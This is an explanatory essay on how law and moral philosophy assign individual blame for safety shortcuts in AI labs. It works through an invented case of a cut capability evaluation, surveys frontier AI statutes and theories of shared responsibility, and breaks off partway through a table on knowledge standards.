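# Proving that individuals are to blame for safety shortcuts taken by many people in AI labs

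## What has to be proved against a person, and how a lab decides

As safety measures, AI labs test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, limit what users can get the models to do, and monitor them after release. A safety shortcut is a decision or omission that drops, shortens or overrides a measure the lab had promised or planned, or had been advised to take. Dozens of people have usually contributed to a shortcut that ends in harm, and lawyers, ethicists and legislators disagree about who should answer for it. Some would hold responsible only the people who knew of the shortcut or the danger. Others would make named senior people liable for failing to take reasonable steps, or would hold people liable because their post gave them power over the failure. Still others would penalise only the firm. These positions differ mainly in what a prosecutor or claimant must prove, and the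 way a lab makes decisions affects how hard that is to prove.

### A release with two weeks missing

In an invented case, a lab's chief executive announces in March that a new model will go on sale on 1 June. The evaluation team has planned three weeks in May to test whether the model can break into hospital and industrial computer networks with little human help. Training overruns, and the head of product asks whether the tests can fit into one week. The head of evaluations replies, copying in the chief executive, that one week covers the short exercises but not the long ones, in which the model works on a target for days. The head of product tells her to go with one week, and the chief executive does not reply. On 29 May the release committee reads a summary with good results on the short exercises and a line about further testing after launch, and approves the release. In August an extortion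 gang uses the model to shut down a hospital group's systems, and four patients die. The evaluation team runs the long exercises in September and finds that the model could already break into such networks when it was released.

Labs differ in their job titles and committees, but they make decisions in much the same order of steps, which California's frontier AI law roughly outlines. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and pre-release review.

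Senior people, such as the chief executive, the head of research or whoever controls the budget, approve training because it commits a great deal of money and computing power. They also tend to set the date. Specialist researchers and engineers, and their manager, are responsible for evaluation. They design and run the tests, but someone else usually decides what to do about the findings. Other engineers handle safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters and protect the model's files from theft. They depend on the evaluators, since nobody builds a defence against an ability that the tests did not show. In the invented case, the safeguards team may have done its job well with the information it had.

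At release, a committee or a single executive weighs the test results and the safeguards together. California's list extends this review to extensive use of a model inside the lab, so the key decision can come weeks before customers see the product. After release, analysts and on-call engineers watch for misuse and decide whether to suspend accounts or raise an alarm. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

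The ten matters all concern how a lab makes decisions, and none requires it to publish the names of the people who make them. One does cover "internal governance practices", though, and some labs may choose to name a person who signs off.

### Conduct, cause and fault

A case against an individual normally needs three things: something the person did or failed to do, a link between that and the harm, and some degree of fault.

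The head of product acted when he ordered the shorter test, but the chief executive only failed to answer a message. The law generally holds a person liable for failing to act only if they had a duty to act. That duty may come from a statute, from a contract of employment, or from having taken charge of the task or created the danger. The head of evaluations is harder to judge because she gave a warning and then ran the short test. She failed in her duty if her post required her to stop a release she thought unsafe, but not if it required her only to report it.

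For causation, a court would have to find that the missing two weeks would have exposed the ability, that the committee would then have delayed the launch or ordered stronger safeguards, and that the gang would have failed as a result instead of switching to another model. The September results make the first finding fairly safe, say 90 per cent likely. Suppose the evidence puts each of the other two at 70 per cent, assuming the one before it holds. Each finding is then more likely than not, but all three together are not, at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44 per cent. Courts seldom multiply like this, and a jury that took the findings one by one might well find for the patients' families. A criminal jury would have trouble with the second and third findings even on their own.

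Legislators can avoid the difficulty by penalising the shortcut instead of the harm. A rule against skipping a promised test can be enforced without showing that patients died or guessing what the committee would have done.

### The ladder of fault

There are several degrees of fault, and legal systems define them slightly differently. A head of product can be at fault to any of these degrees, depending on his state of mind.

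- Intention: he wants the harm to happen. He would have to have shortened the test so that someone could attack a hospital. Hardly anyone in a lab will ever stand here.
- Knowledge: he is practically certain of the danger. An engineer has shown him the model taking over a test network, and he knows that the release version has no safeguard against it. The law often counts wilful blindness as knowledge too. He believes that the long exercises would go badly, and he cancels them in order not to find out.
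- Recklessness: he sees a serious risk and runs it without good reason. He understands from the reply why the long exercises matter, and he goes ahead to keep the June date.
- Negligence: he does not see the risk, but a competent head of product would have. He reads the reply as a grumble about scheduling and never asks what the long exercises are for. Civil courts can act on an ordinary lapse of this kind, while criminal courts, where they punish negligence at all, usually want a gross one.
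- Strict liability: his state of mind is irrelevant. It is enough that the lab released the model without the full test, or, under some rules, that he held a post with the power to prevent it. He could be liable even if a scheduling error had dropped the long exercises and he had taken every sensible precaution against such errors.

On the facts as told, the dispute would be about whether he was reckless or negligent, which depends on whether the reply made him aware of a danger or only of a gap in the timetable.

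A rule must also specify what the person has to have intended or known, which matters at least as much as the level of fault it requires. The head of product intended to shorten the test but did not intend anyone to die. A ban on intentionally skipping a promised test would easily catch him, but a ban on intentionally causing death would not. Lab staff will nearly always have meant to take the shortcut and hardly ever have meant the result, so a proposal that sounds lenient because it requires intent can be strict if the person need only have intended the shortcut.

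### What "standard of proof" runs together

People who argue over the "standard of proof" for lab executives are often arguing about different things. The fault element is the state of mind or conduct the law requires for a person to be at fault. The burden of proof is which side must prove the point. The degree of proof is how sure the court must be, usually "more likely than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

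Suppose a judge, after hearing all the evidence, thinks it 70 per cent likely that the head of product was reckless. In a criminal trial, the judge must acquit him. Courts avoid putting a figure on reasonable doubt, but 70 per cent is clearly too low to convict. If a regulator sues him for a civil penalty under a rule that also requires recklessness, the regulator wins on the same evidence because a civil case requires a lower degree of proof.

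If key messages are missing and the judge in the civil case cannot tell whether the executive was reckless, the side with the burden of proof loses. Ordinarily that is the regulator. If the statute presumes recklessness until the executive disproves it, the executive loses, even though the fault element and the standard of proof are the same.

The fault element can also change while the standard of proof stays the same. A criminal court might have no reasonable doubt that a competent person would have kept the long exercises, but still doubt that this particular man saw the danger. It would convict him under a rule of negligence and acquit him under a rule of recklessness. The fault element matters for firms too, as a bill in Illinois shows. According to its synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would free a frontier developer from liability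 for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under such a rule, a lab that was careless but not reckless would escape liability, even if a civil court still required proof only that something was more likely than not.

California's law, for example, gives each side its own burden and degree of proof when an employee who reported dangers sues over retaliation. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the lab's action against them. If they do, the lab must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a degree of proof between the usual civil and criminal ones, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

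A rule that requires a more serious kind of fault is therefore not always harder to prove. If a court is 70 per cent sure that an executive knew of a danger and 85 per cent sure that he fell short of competent practice, a civil court would find him liable under a rule that requires knowledge, but a criminal court probably would not convict him under a rule that requires only negligence.

### What frontier AI law imposes, and on whom

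Four laws matter most here, and as of December 2026 only two are in force. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The EU AI Act's safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission began enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's rules on state filings and whistleblower protection start in January 2027, and its requirements for the framework and a yearly audit start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive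 AI law as of September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

| Law | Binding | Main penalty | Fault element |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developer: up to $1 million per violation | None stated for breaking its own framework; honest and reasonable misstatements escape |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California |
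| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 2027, in part 2028 | Large developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Provider: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intention or negligence |

All three American laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework, and prohibit it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The invented case shows the drawback. If the lab's framework promised three weeks of testing, the lab broke the law on the day it released the model, whatever anyone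 was thinking and whether or not anyone died. If the framework promised "appropriate" testing, there may be no breach. A lab can also rewrite its framework, and California allows it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Read literally, the law would let a lab lower its own testing requirement in May and announce the change in June, after the launch.

European law gives labs less discretion. Article 55, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to document their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission can also demand documents, gain access to models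 and order corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines where a provider "intentionally or negligently" infringed the rules. This fault requirement applies to the infringement, not to any harm. The maximum fine for a lab with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

None of the four laws makes an employee or executive liable for a safety shortcut as such, though legislators have proposed bills that would. The European fine falls on the "provider". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* includes natural persons, but only those who put a model on the market under their own name or trademark, which a head of product does not do. California's penalties fall on the large developer. Its law requires labs to share staff warnings, and the lab's responses, with officers and directors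 every quarter. That could help prove what those people knew, but the law sets no personal penalty for ignoring a warning. Labs do not share a warning with an officer whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

New York's and Illinois's laws come a little closer to covering individuals, mostly by accident of drafting. Both define "person" to include an individual, and define a frontier developer as a "person" who trained a frontier model or initiated the training. The main penalties don't reach an ordinary employee, because they apply only above $500 million in revenue. But the revenue test also counts companies that the person controls, so a founder who has a controlling stake and personally ordered the training run could count as a large frontier developer under a literal reading. A court would probably reject that reading, because the duties of a large frontier developer are written for an organisation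 with a website, owners and offices.

Both states also provide for fines of $1,000 a day when "any person" operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement or files false information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the fine for each day "the entity" fails to file or correct the information, which suggests that the firm is liable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the wider term "the person" instead. Even under that wording, the fines cover only disclosure failures and would not apply to the two missing weeks of testing.

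The disclosure statement must name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. From 2028, the Illinois audit must assess the lab's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement its safety duties. This is the closest any of these laws comes to establishing who is in charge, but the only individual who must sign the audit report is the outside auditor.

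Individuals therefore still face liability mainly under general negligence and criminal law, which the three state laws expressly preserve. New York's law also preserves a lab's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Because "person" can mean an individual, a lab facing a claim over the hospital deaths could blame its own head of product.

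## Why fault is hard to locate when many people contribute

If the lab does blame its head of product, he can easily reply that the chief executive set the date, the head of evaluations ran the short test, and the release committee approved the launch. Each of them could say much the same about the others.

So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson rejected both and proposed asking what each official caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

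The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of dismissing bugs as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a person, and companies' freedom to own software without answering for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit these barriers. After the hospital attack, the lab's lawyers could try all four, starting with the argument that no test finds everything a model can do.

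Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart gave the term a narrower meaning in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reserve it for situations in which it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible. The difference matters in court because on Thompson's description somebody may well be at fault but hard to find, while on the narrower one there is no such person.

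### Cause, knowledge, authority and time

Fault would be easy to prove against one person who caused the shortcut, knew the danger, had the authority to prevent it and stayed in the job throughout. In a large organisation, different people tend to meet each of these conditions.

The head of evaluations knew what the short test left out but couldn't move the launch. The committee could, but its members had seen only good results and a vague line about later testing. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes the same split in the history of organisational disasters, where people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, people with the power may not have known, and some of those who built the faulty structure have left. Staff turnover could easily create the same problem in a lab. A new head of evaluations who started on 25 May would have inherited a test already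 cut to one week, and her predecessor would have left before anyone approved the release. Combining what each person knew, which lawyers call collective knowledge, can show what the firm knew, but not that any one person knew all of it.

But Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, an executive can be at fault without having foreseen the particular lapse if lapses of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the chief executive, who set the date and received the warning, understood what the long exercises were for.

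Causation is also hard to prove. The ordinary legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for the person's act. If seven reviewers approve a release and four votes are enough, no single vote made a difference, so under this test none of the reviewers caused the harm. Thompson objects that if "someone else would have done it" works as an excuse for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody did it. Many philosophers and some lawyers therefore use a looser test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and was sufficient for the outcome. Any four of the seven votes form such a set, since three would not be enough, so each of the seven votes counts as a cause.

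### How much one approval counts

Calling all seven reviewers causes leaves out something that most people would want to say, which is that a yes vote matters more when the vote is close. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), put a number on it. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's alone. Someone who was not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

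| What happened | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers approve 7–0, and four votes suffice | 3 | 1/4 each |
| The same panel approves 4–3 | 0 | 1 for each yes vote, 0 for each no vote |
| A release needs five sign-offs, and all five managers sign | 0 | 1 each |
| Three engineers each skip a check, and any one omission is enough for the harm | 2 | 1/3 each |

In the unanimous vote, three other reviewers would have to switch before the result depended on the one who is left. For the skipped checks, suppose a misuse alarm turns on only after all three engineers have done their checks. If none of them does, two would have to do their checks before the third's omission mattered. But if any one check would have caught the danger by itself, each engineer could have prevented the harm alone, and each has a degree of 1.

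These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, so the five managers' degrees can add up to five. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same measure, says that it "does not act like probability at all". Adding a sixth compulsory signature therefore leaves the first five managers exactly as responsible as before, as long as each signature is a real veto. Extra votes on a majority panel do reduce each reviewer's responsibility. If five votes are needed and nine reviewers vote 9–0, each reviewer's degree falls to 1/5.

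A defence lawyer would quickly find weaknesses in the measure. In an election example from the 2014 paper, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The first has a degree of 1, but the second gets 1/2, because their three votes would have been decisive if the first had split the eight evenly. A junior reviewer whom the chair could always outvote might fairly object to being assigned responsibility on that basis.

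A person's degree of responsibility also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, but the second would have done so otherwise. The child who threw first is the only cause. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may suppose that the second rock misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that out because the second child's aim was perfect. Lawyers would have the same argument about the extortion gang if a rival lab's model could have done the job just as well.

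A person can have a degree of responsibility of 1 without being at fault, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the person's alternatives. For example, a reviewer who studied everything carefully and voted yes in a 4–3 decision has a degree of 1 but may have done nothing wrong.

### What the person believed

For that reason they define blame separately. A person's degree of blame is the average of the degrees of responsibility they would have had in each situation they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets without knowing it. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

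Suppose one of the seven reviewers, just before the vote, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other six are evenly split and an 80 per cent chance that they will all approve. If she votes yes, her degree of blame for the release is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/4, or 0.4. If she also thinks a release has a 10 per cent chance of leading to serious harm, whatever the vote count, her blame for the harm is 0.04. Suppose also that she skimmed the evaluation, and a proper reading would have raised her estimate from 10 per cent to 50. Her blame for the harm, measured by what she should have believed, is 0.2, five times as much.

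Chockler and Halpern leave open whether blame should be calculated from a person's actual beliefs or from the beliefs they should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, and a patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had if he had known the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. The lawyer's job is to persuade the court to use the second set of beliefs. The same distinction separates rules that require proof of knowledge from rules that require people to take reasonable steps.

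A reviewer's blame falls as she grows more confident that her colleagues will approve. If she is certain of a unanimous vote, her blame for the release drops from 0.4 to 0.25. The lower number may accurately reflect how much she expected her vote to matter, but it would be a poor excuse, because people who think their choice won't matter tend to choose worse.

### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2019) tested this on 252 people in Bonn, most of them students. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone between saving a mouse for no money and having it gassed for €10. In the other, 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without seeing what the others chose. Everyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person in a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice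 died. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were healthy animals that laboratories had no use for and would otherwise have gassed.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, although eight mice were at stake instead of one, and every group lost its mice. People took the money more often when they thought their own choice was less likely to be decisive (rank correlation −0.54).

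The gap widened in a second experiment, which replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups. When Falk and colleagues had everyone choose again, the share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but barely changed among people deciding alone. In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. In that version, 72.1 per cent took the money, as did about 95 per cent of those who chose after somebody had already destroyed the donation.

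On Chockler and Halpern's measure, if five people in a group of eight take the money, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5 for the dead mice, while someone who takes it alone has a degree of 1. Most of the people who chose to kill therefore had the lowest degree of responsibility under the arrangement that killed every mouse.

The results apply only partly to AI labs. The participants were strangers with €10 at stake who could not talk to one another, while lab staff know their colleagues, can argue, and may be risking their jobs. The difference in voting rules matters even more. In Bonn one selfish choice was enough to do the harm, so a person who refused could expect someone else to cause it anyway. If a release needs five signatures, one refusal stops it, and Falk and colleagues did not test that rule. The experiment is closer to the position of an engineer whom the lab could quickly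 replace, or of an executive who believes that a rival will release a similar model anyway. The sequential version also resembles a chain of approvals in which the last person to sign can see that everyone else has approved.

None of this makes the participants blameless, because they knew the rule and the consequences of taking the money. Even among people who put their chance of being decisive at zero, about 18 per cent refused. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him.

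### A release that most of the reviewers think unsafe

In a harder case, nobody is selfish and everyone votes honestly. This case adapts a voting paradox that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used to argue that groups can be responsible in their own right. Three reviewers must decide whether a model is safe to release. Under the lab's rules, it is safe if the tests are complete and the safeguards work, and the panel votes on those two questions separately.

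| | Tests complete? | Safeguards work? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a three-member panel votes separately on whether a model's tests are complete and whether its safeguards work. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the model is released, although two members think it unsafe because each rejects a different point. In Pettit's own example, all three voters oppose the outcome. Three co-workers vote on whether a workplace danger is serious, whether a safety device would help, and whether they can bear the pay cut that would fund it. Each rejects a different point and therefore opposes the cut, yet all three points pass. Pettit concludes that people who think the cut unfair can blame only the group, a conclusion that also appeals to those who want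 only the firm held responsible.

Any one of the three reviewers could have blocked the release. If B had voted no on the tests, that question would have failed and the release with it. The same is true of C on the safeguards and A on either question, so all three helped to cause the release. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that a person is responsible for an outcome if they chose freely, helped to cause it, and had a reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to make them a cause of it. B's responsibility then depends on whether it would have been reasonable for her to vote against her own belief about the tests to block a release she thought unsafe. If so, she is responsible. But if she must answer each question honestly, she had no acceptable alternative, and Pettit is right. Braham and van Hees say that he never settled the point. They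 admit that tactical voting is harder to defend when the members are experts answering factual questions, as they generally are on a safety panel.

But a reviewer can do more than vote. B could have said that she thought the release was unsafe and asked for a vote on that question, which she would have won with C's support. If the rules allowed this and she kept quiet, she may be at fault for her silence. If they did not, whoever wrote the rules may be at fault.

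Whether the tests were complete and the safeguards worked also matters. Suppose the tests were incomplete and the safeguards did not work. Then B was wrong about the tests and C about the safeguards, the questions on which their yes votes counted, and A was wrong about both. Braham and van Hees mention a reply to Pettit by Frank Hindriks, who holds that people can be answerable for such errors. That seems right when the error was careless. A divided vote is not enough to make responsibility disappear completely. That can happen, but only if all three looked properly, voted honestly, and had no chance to object to the result.

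In their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees argue more firmly that tactical voting is a reasonable option, so the paradox frees no one from responsibility. They still think that responsibility can vanish in other ways, such as through a false but justified belief or a failure of coordination. For example, two friends who forget to agree on a meeting place may guess and go to different ones, though neither had a better option. Two engineers who lose contact during an attack and guess wrongly which system the other is shutting down could be just as blameless.

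Braham and van Hees's main result is a theorem about decision procedures. They prove that if a procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and never makes different people responsible for different features of it, then one person can force any result, whatever the others do. A procedure that gives no one this power will therefore sometimes leave nobody responsible, or divide responsibility for an outcome's features among different people. They don't show how often this happens, and they assume that every feature of an outcome might matter. They would rather accept divided responsibility than let culpable managers escape blame.

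Divided responsibility suits the hospital case. The head of product would answer for the two missing weeks, and the committee for launching on the basis of a summary. Thompson similarly recommends describing an outcome narrowly, since it is easier to find who dropped a precaution than who caused an environmental disaster. He concedes that this leaves something unaccounted for, because the individual failings can look small beside the damage even after investigators have given each person their due. In the hospital case, a curt reply, an unanswered message and a hurried meeting may not fully account for four deaths.

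### Whether AI adds a gap of its own

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines what philosophers call a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the amount we strongly intuit someone should bear. One of its examples is the ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts failed to identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Other examples involve AI, such as a system Andreas Matthias described in 2004 that learns to recognise lung cancer in biopsy images and may raise false alarms. The worry is that nobody has enough control over the system's learning to be held responsible for its mistakes.

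In *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) argues that responsibility gaps in AI are older problems. If AI systems are not responsible agents, the gap is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome. If AI systems are responsible agents, they raise the same questions as other responsible collectives. On this view, AI adds scale and new things to be responsible for, such as training data and training criteria.

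This goes too far as a general claim. If a programmer builds and releases a model alone, takes every known precaution, and is then astonished by what it does, there may still be a responsibility gap even though only one person was involved. Da Silva also doubts that the two problems match exactly, and points out that the voting paradox needs only three people.

For safety shortcuts, however, Llorca Albareda is close to right. Matthias's gap depends on the makers being unable to predict or control the system. In the invented case, the lab did not know what its model could do because it had cancelled the exercises that would have shown it. The head of product may not have foreseen an attack on a hospital, but he could foresee that he would not know the result of a test he had cut. Unpredictability is a much better defence for a lab that ran the full three weeks of testing and was still surprised.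 Da Silva also reports a stricter definition by Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists only if, among other things, nobody is responsible for the harmful act. A human gang carried out this attack, so there is no gap under that definition.

Some apparent gaps in responsibility come from badly designed jobs. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI worsens the problem of many hands, and that a responsibility is fairly assigned only if the task is clear, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, it says an engineer should not be made responsible for delivering on time if that conflicts with the duty to make the system safe. The head of product had to meet a launch date and also decided how long the tests would run. Whoever gave him both tasks is also answerable, even if the head of product has more to answer for.

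### Missing fault and missing proof

Suppose someone deleted the long exercises from the test schedule through an account that three engineers shared, and all three deny it. One of them is at fault, but on the evidence each is only one-third likely to be the culprit, so a claim against any of them fails even under the civil standard, unless the law shifts the burden of proof. A log showing who was using the account would identify the culprit. Now suppose the three reviewers examined everything properly and had no way to object. A perfect record of their work would only confirm that none of them was to blame, and fixing the problem would require a better voting rule.

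The hospital case is difficult mostly because proof is lacking. There are facts about whether the head of product understood the warning and why the chief executive never replied, even if only those two people know them.

Investigators sometimes choose not to look for individual fault. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people but said that its aim was not "to assign individual blame". Thompson quotes a co-chair's later explanation that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The commission was a political body with members from both parties. A lab reviewing its own release faces different pressures, but has at least as much reason to leave names out. If it did, a reader of its findings could not tell whether nobody was at fault, the evidence was insufficient, or the reviewers had never investigated who was responsible.

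## The case for punishing only those who knew

When it is unclear who was at fault, a cautious option is to punish only those who knew. Under a knowledge standard, people are liable only if the prosecutor or claimant proves that they knew of the shortcut or the danger, or deliberately avoided knowing.

The best argument for punishing only those who knew is that a conviction brands a person as a wrongdoer, which is unjust if they acted in honest ignorance. It can also put them in prison for years, whereas a civil judgment costs money, which the firm or its insurer often pays. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold the metal. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence, and a jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court overturned the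 conviction because theft requires a guilty mind, and it refused to assume that Congress had dropped that requirement just by leaving it out of the statute.

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also argued that people are freer if the criminal law punishes only what they choose to do, because they can stay out of prison by choosing well and can plan their lives accordingly. Unless an executive knows that his lab has skipped a test, he can't choose to stop the release because of it, and he may learn from a jury only years later what he should have noticed.

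A knowledge standard also protects junior staff who saw only part of what was happening. In the hospital case, an engineer opened the model to the public on 1 June. She had a signed approval and no reason to ask about test schedules, and hardly anyone would want her prosecuted. But this protection is limited, because the people who know most about a shortcut are often quite junior. If knowledge were all that mattered, an evaluator at the lab would be easier to convict than any member of the release committee. A fair rule would also have to require some authority over the decision, or at least excuse people who passed on a warning.

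### How a prosecutor proves knowledge

Sometimes there is direct evidence that someone knew of the danger. The head of product might have written to a friend that the model would probably get into hospital networks and that he was shipping it anyway, or a colleague might testify that she warned him about this risk in person.

More often a jury has to infer knowledge from circumstances. The head of evaluations copied the chief executive on her reply, which proves only that he received it. If the mail server shows that he opened it, and an hour later he asked the communications team to draft a statement about hospital security, a jury could reasonably conclude that he had read and understood it.

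If a prosecutor can't prove that someone knew because that person deliberately avoided finding out, the prosecutor can try to prove wilful blindness instead. The leading American authority is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any American patents. It didn't tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and concluded that the fryer didn't infringe.

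SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging infringement. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough, borrowing the idea from criminal law, and set two requirements. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both. It had chosen to copy a fryer made for overseas markets, which its president knew would carry no American patent markings, and he could give no innocent reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying.

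Unlike *Global-Tech*, the Model Penal Code doesn't require the prosecutor to prove any deliberate step to avoid the truth. Under the Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. An executive who sees a report titled "Intrusion test: FAILED" and never gets round to opening it could know of the failure under the Code without being wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

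Both legal tests require a high probability, which is a serious problem for AI safety because many safety tests look for dangers that are probably absent. Suppose the head of product privately thought there was a 15 per cent chance that the long exercises would reveal a dangerous ability. With hospitals at stake, that is ample reason to run them, but it is not a high probability. If he cancelled the exercises to avoid finding out, he was reckless, but a court applying either legal test properly would have to find that he did not know of the danger.

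### Knowledge spread across a firm

Knowledge can also be spread across so many employees that none of them knows enough to be liable. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and it had not reported his. The government had to prove that the bank knew of its duty and wilfully disregarded it.

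The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the bank's employees knew. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The appeals court approved the instruction because companies divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise avoid liability by arguing that no single employee had understood what was happening.

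Collective knowledge makes some sense for a firm, which acts through all its employees and can arrange for them to talk to one another, but not for a teller, who knows only her own part. Even against the bank, the jury had to find wilfulness separately, for example from flagrant indifference across the organisation. Later courts have been wary of extending the doctrine. In 2010, in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a jury find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees.

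A different problem arises when one person knew everything but nobody can tell who it was. Suppose a lab sends a failed test result to a mailbox that five managers share. The log shows that exactly one of them opened it, but not which one. All five then approve the release, and all five deny having seen the result. What a manager learns at work generally counts as the firm's knowledge, so the firm can be treated as having known. But each manager is only 20 per cent likely to be the one who looked, so a case against any of them fails, as it would against the three engineers who shared an account. Convicting all five would punish four people who may not have known about the result.

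Further evidence helps less than one might expect. If investigators clear three of the managers, the probability that either of the other two read the result is exactly 50 per cent each, which is not "more likely than not". Suppose instead that one manager cancelled a demonstration for a hospital the next morning, and that she was five times as likely to cancel if she had read the result as if she hadn't. The odds that she read it rise from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, or about 56 per cent. That is just enough for a civil penalty but far too low for prison. To reach 95 per cent from the same starting point, a prosecutor would need evidence 76 times as likely if she had read the result as if she hadn't.

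The four who never opened the message may also have known about the failure. If they all noticed a subject line announcing it, they were aware of a high probability that the model had failed. The Model Penal Code treats that awareness as knowledge, whether or not they opened the message.

### Danger in general, or this test in particular

A knowledge standard must specify which fact the person had to know. At least three facts could qualify, and the head of product's position differs for each.

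| Fact | Likely evidence | Did the head of product know it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can be dangerous | Speeches, interviews, open letters | Almost certainly |
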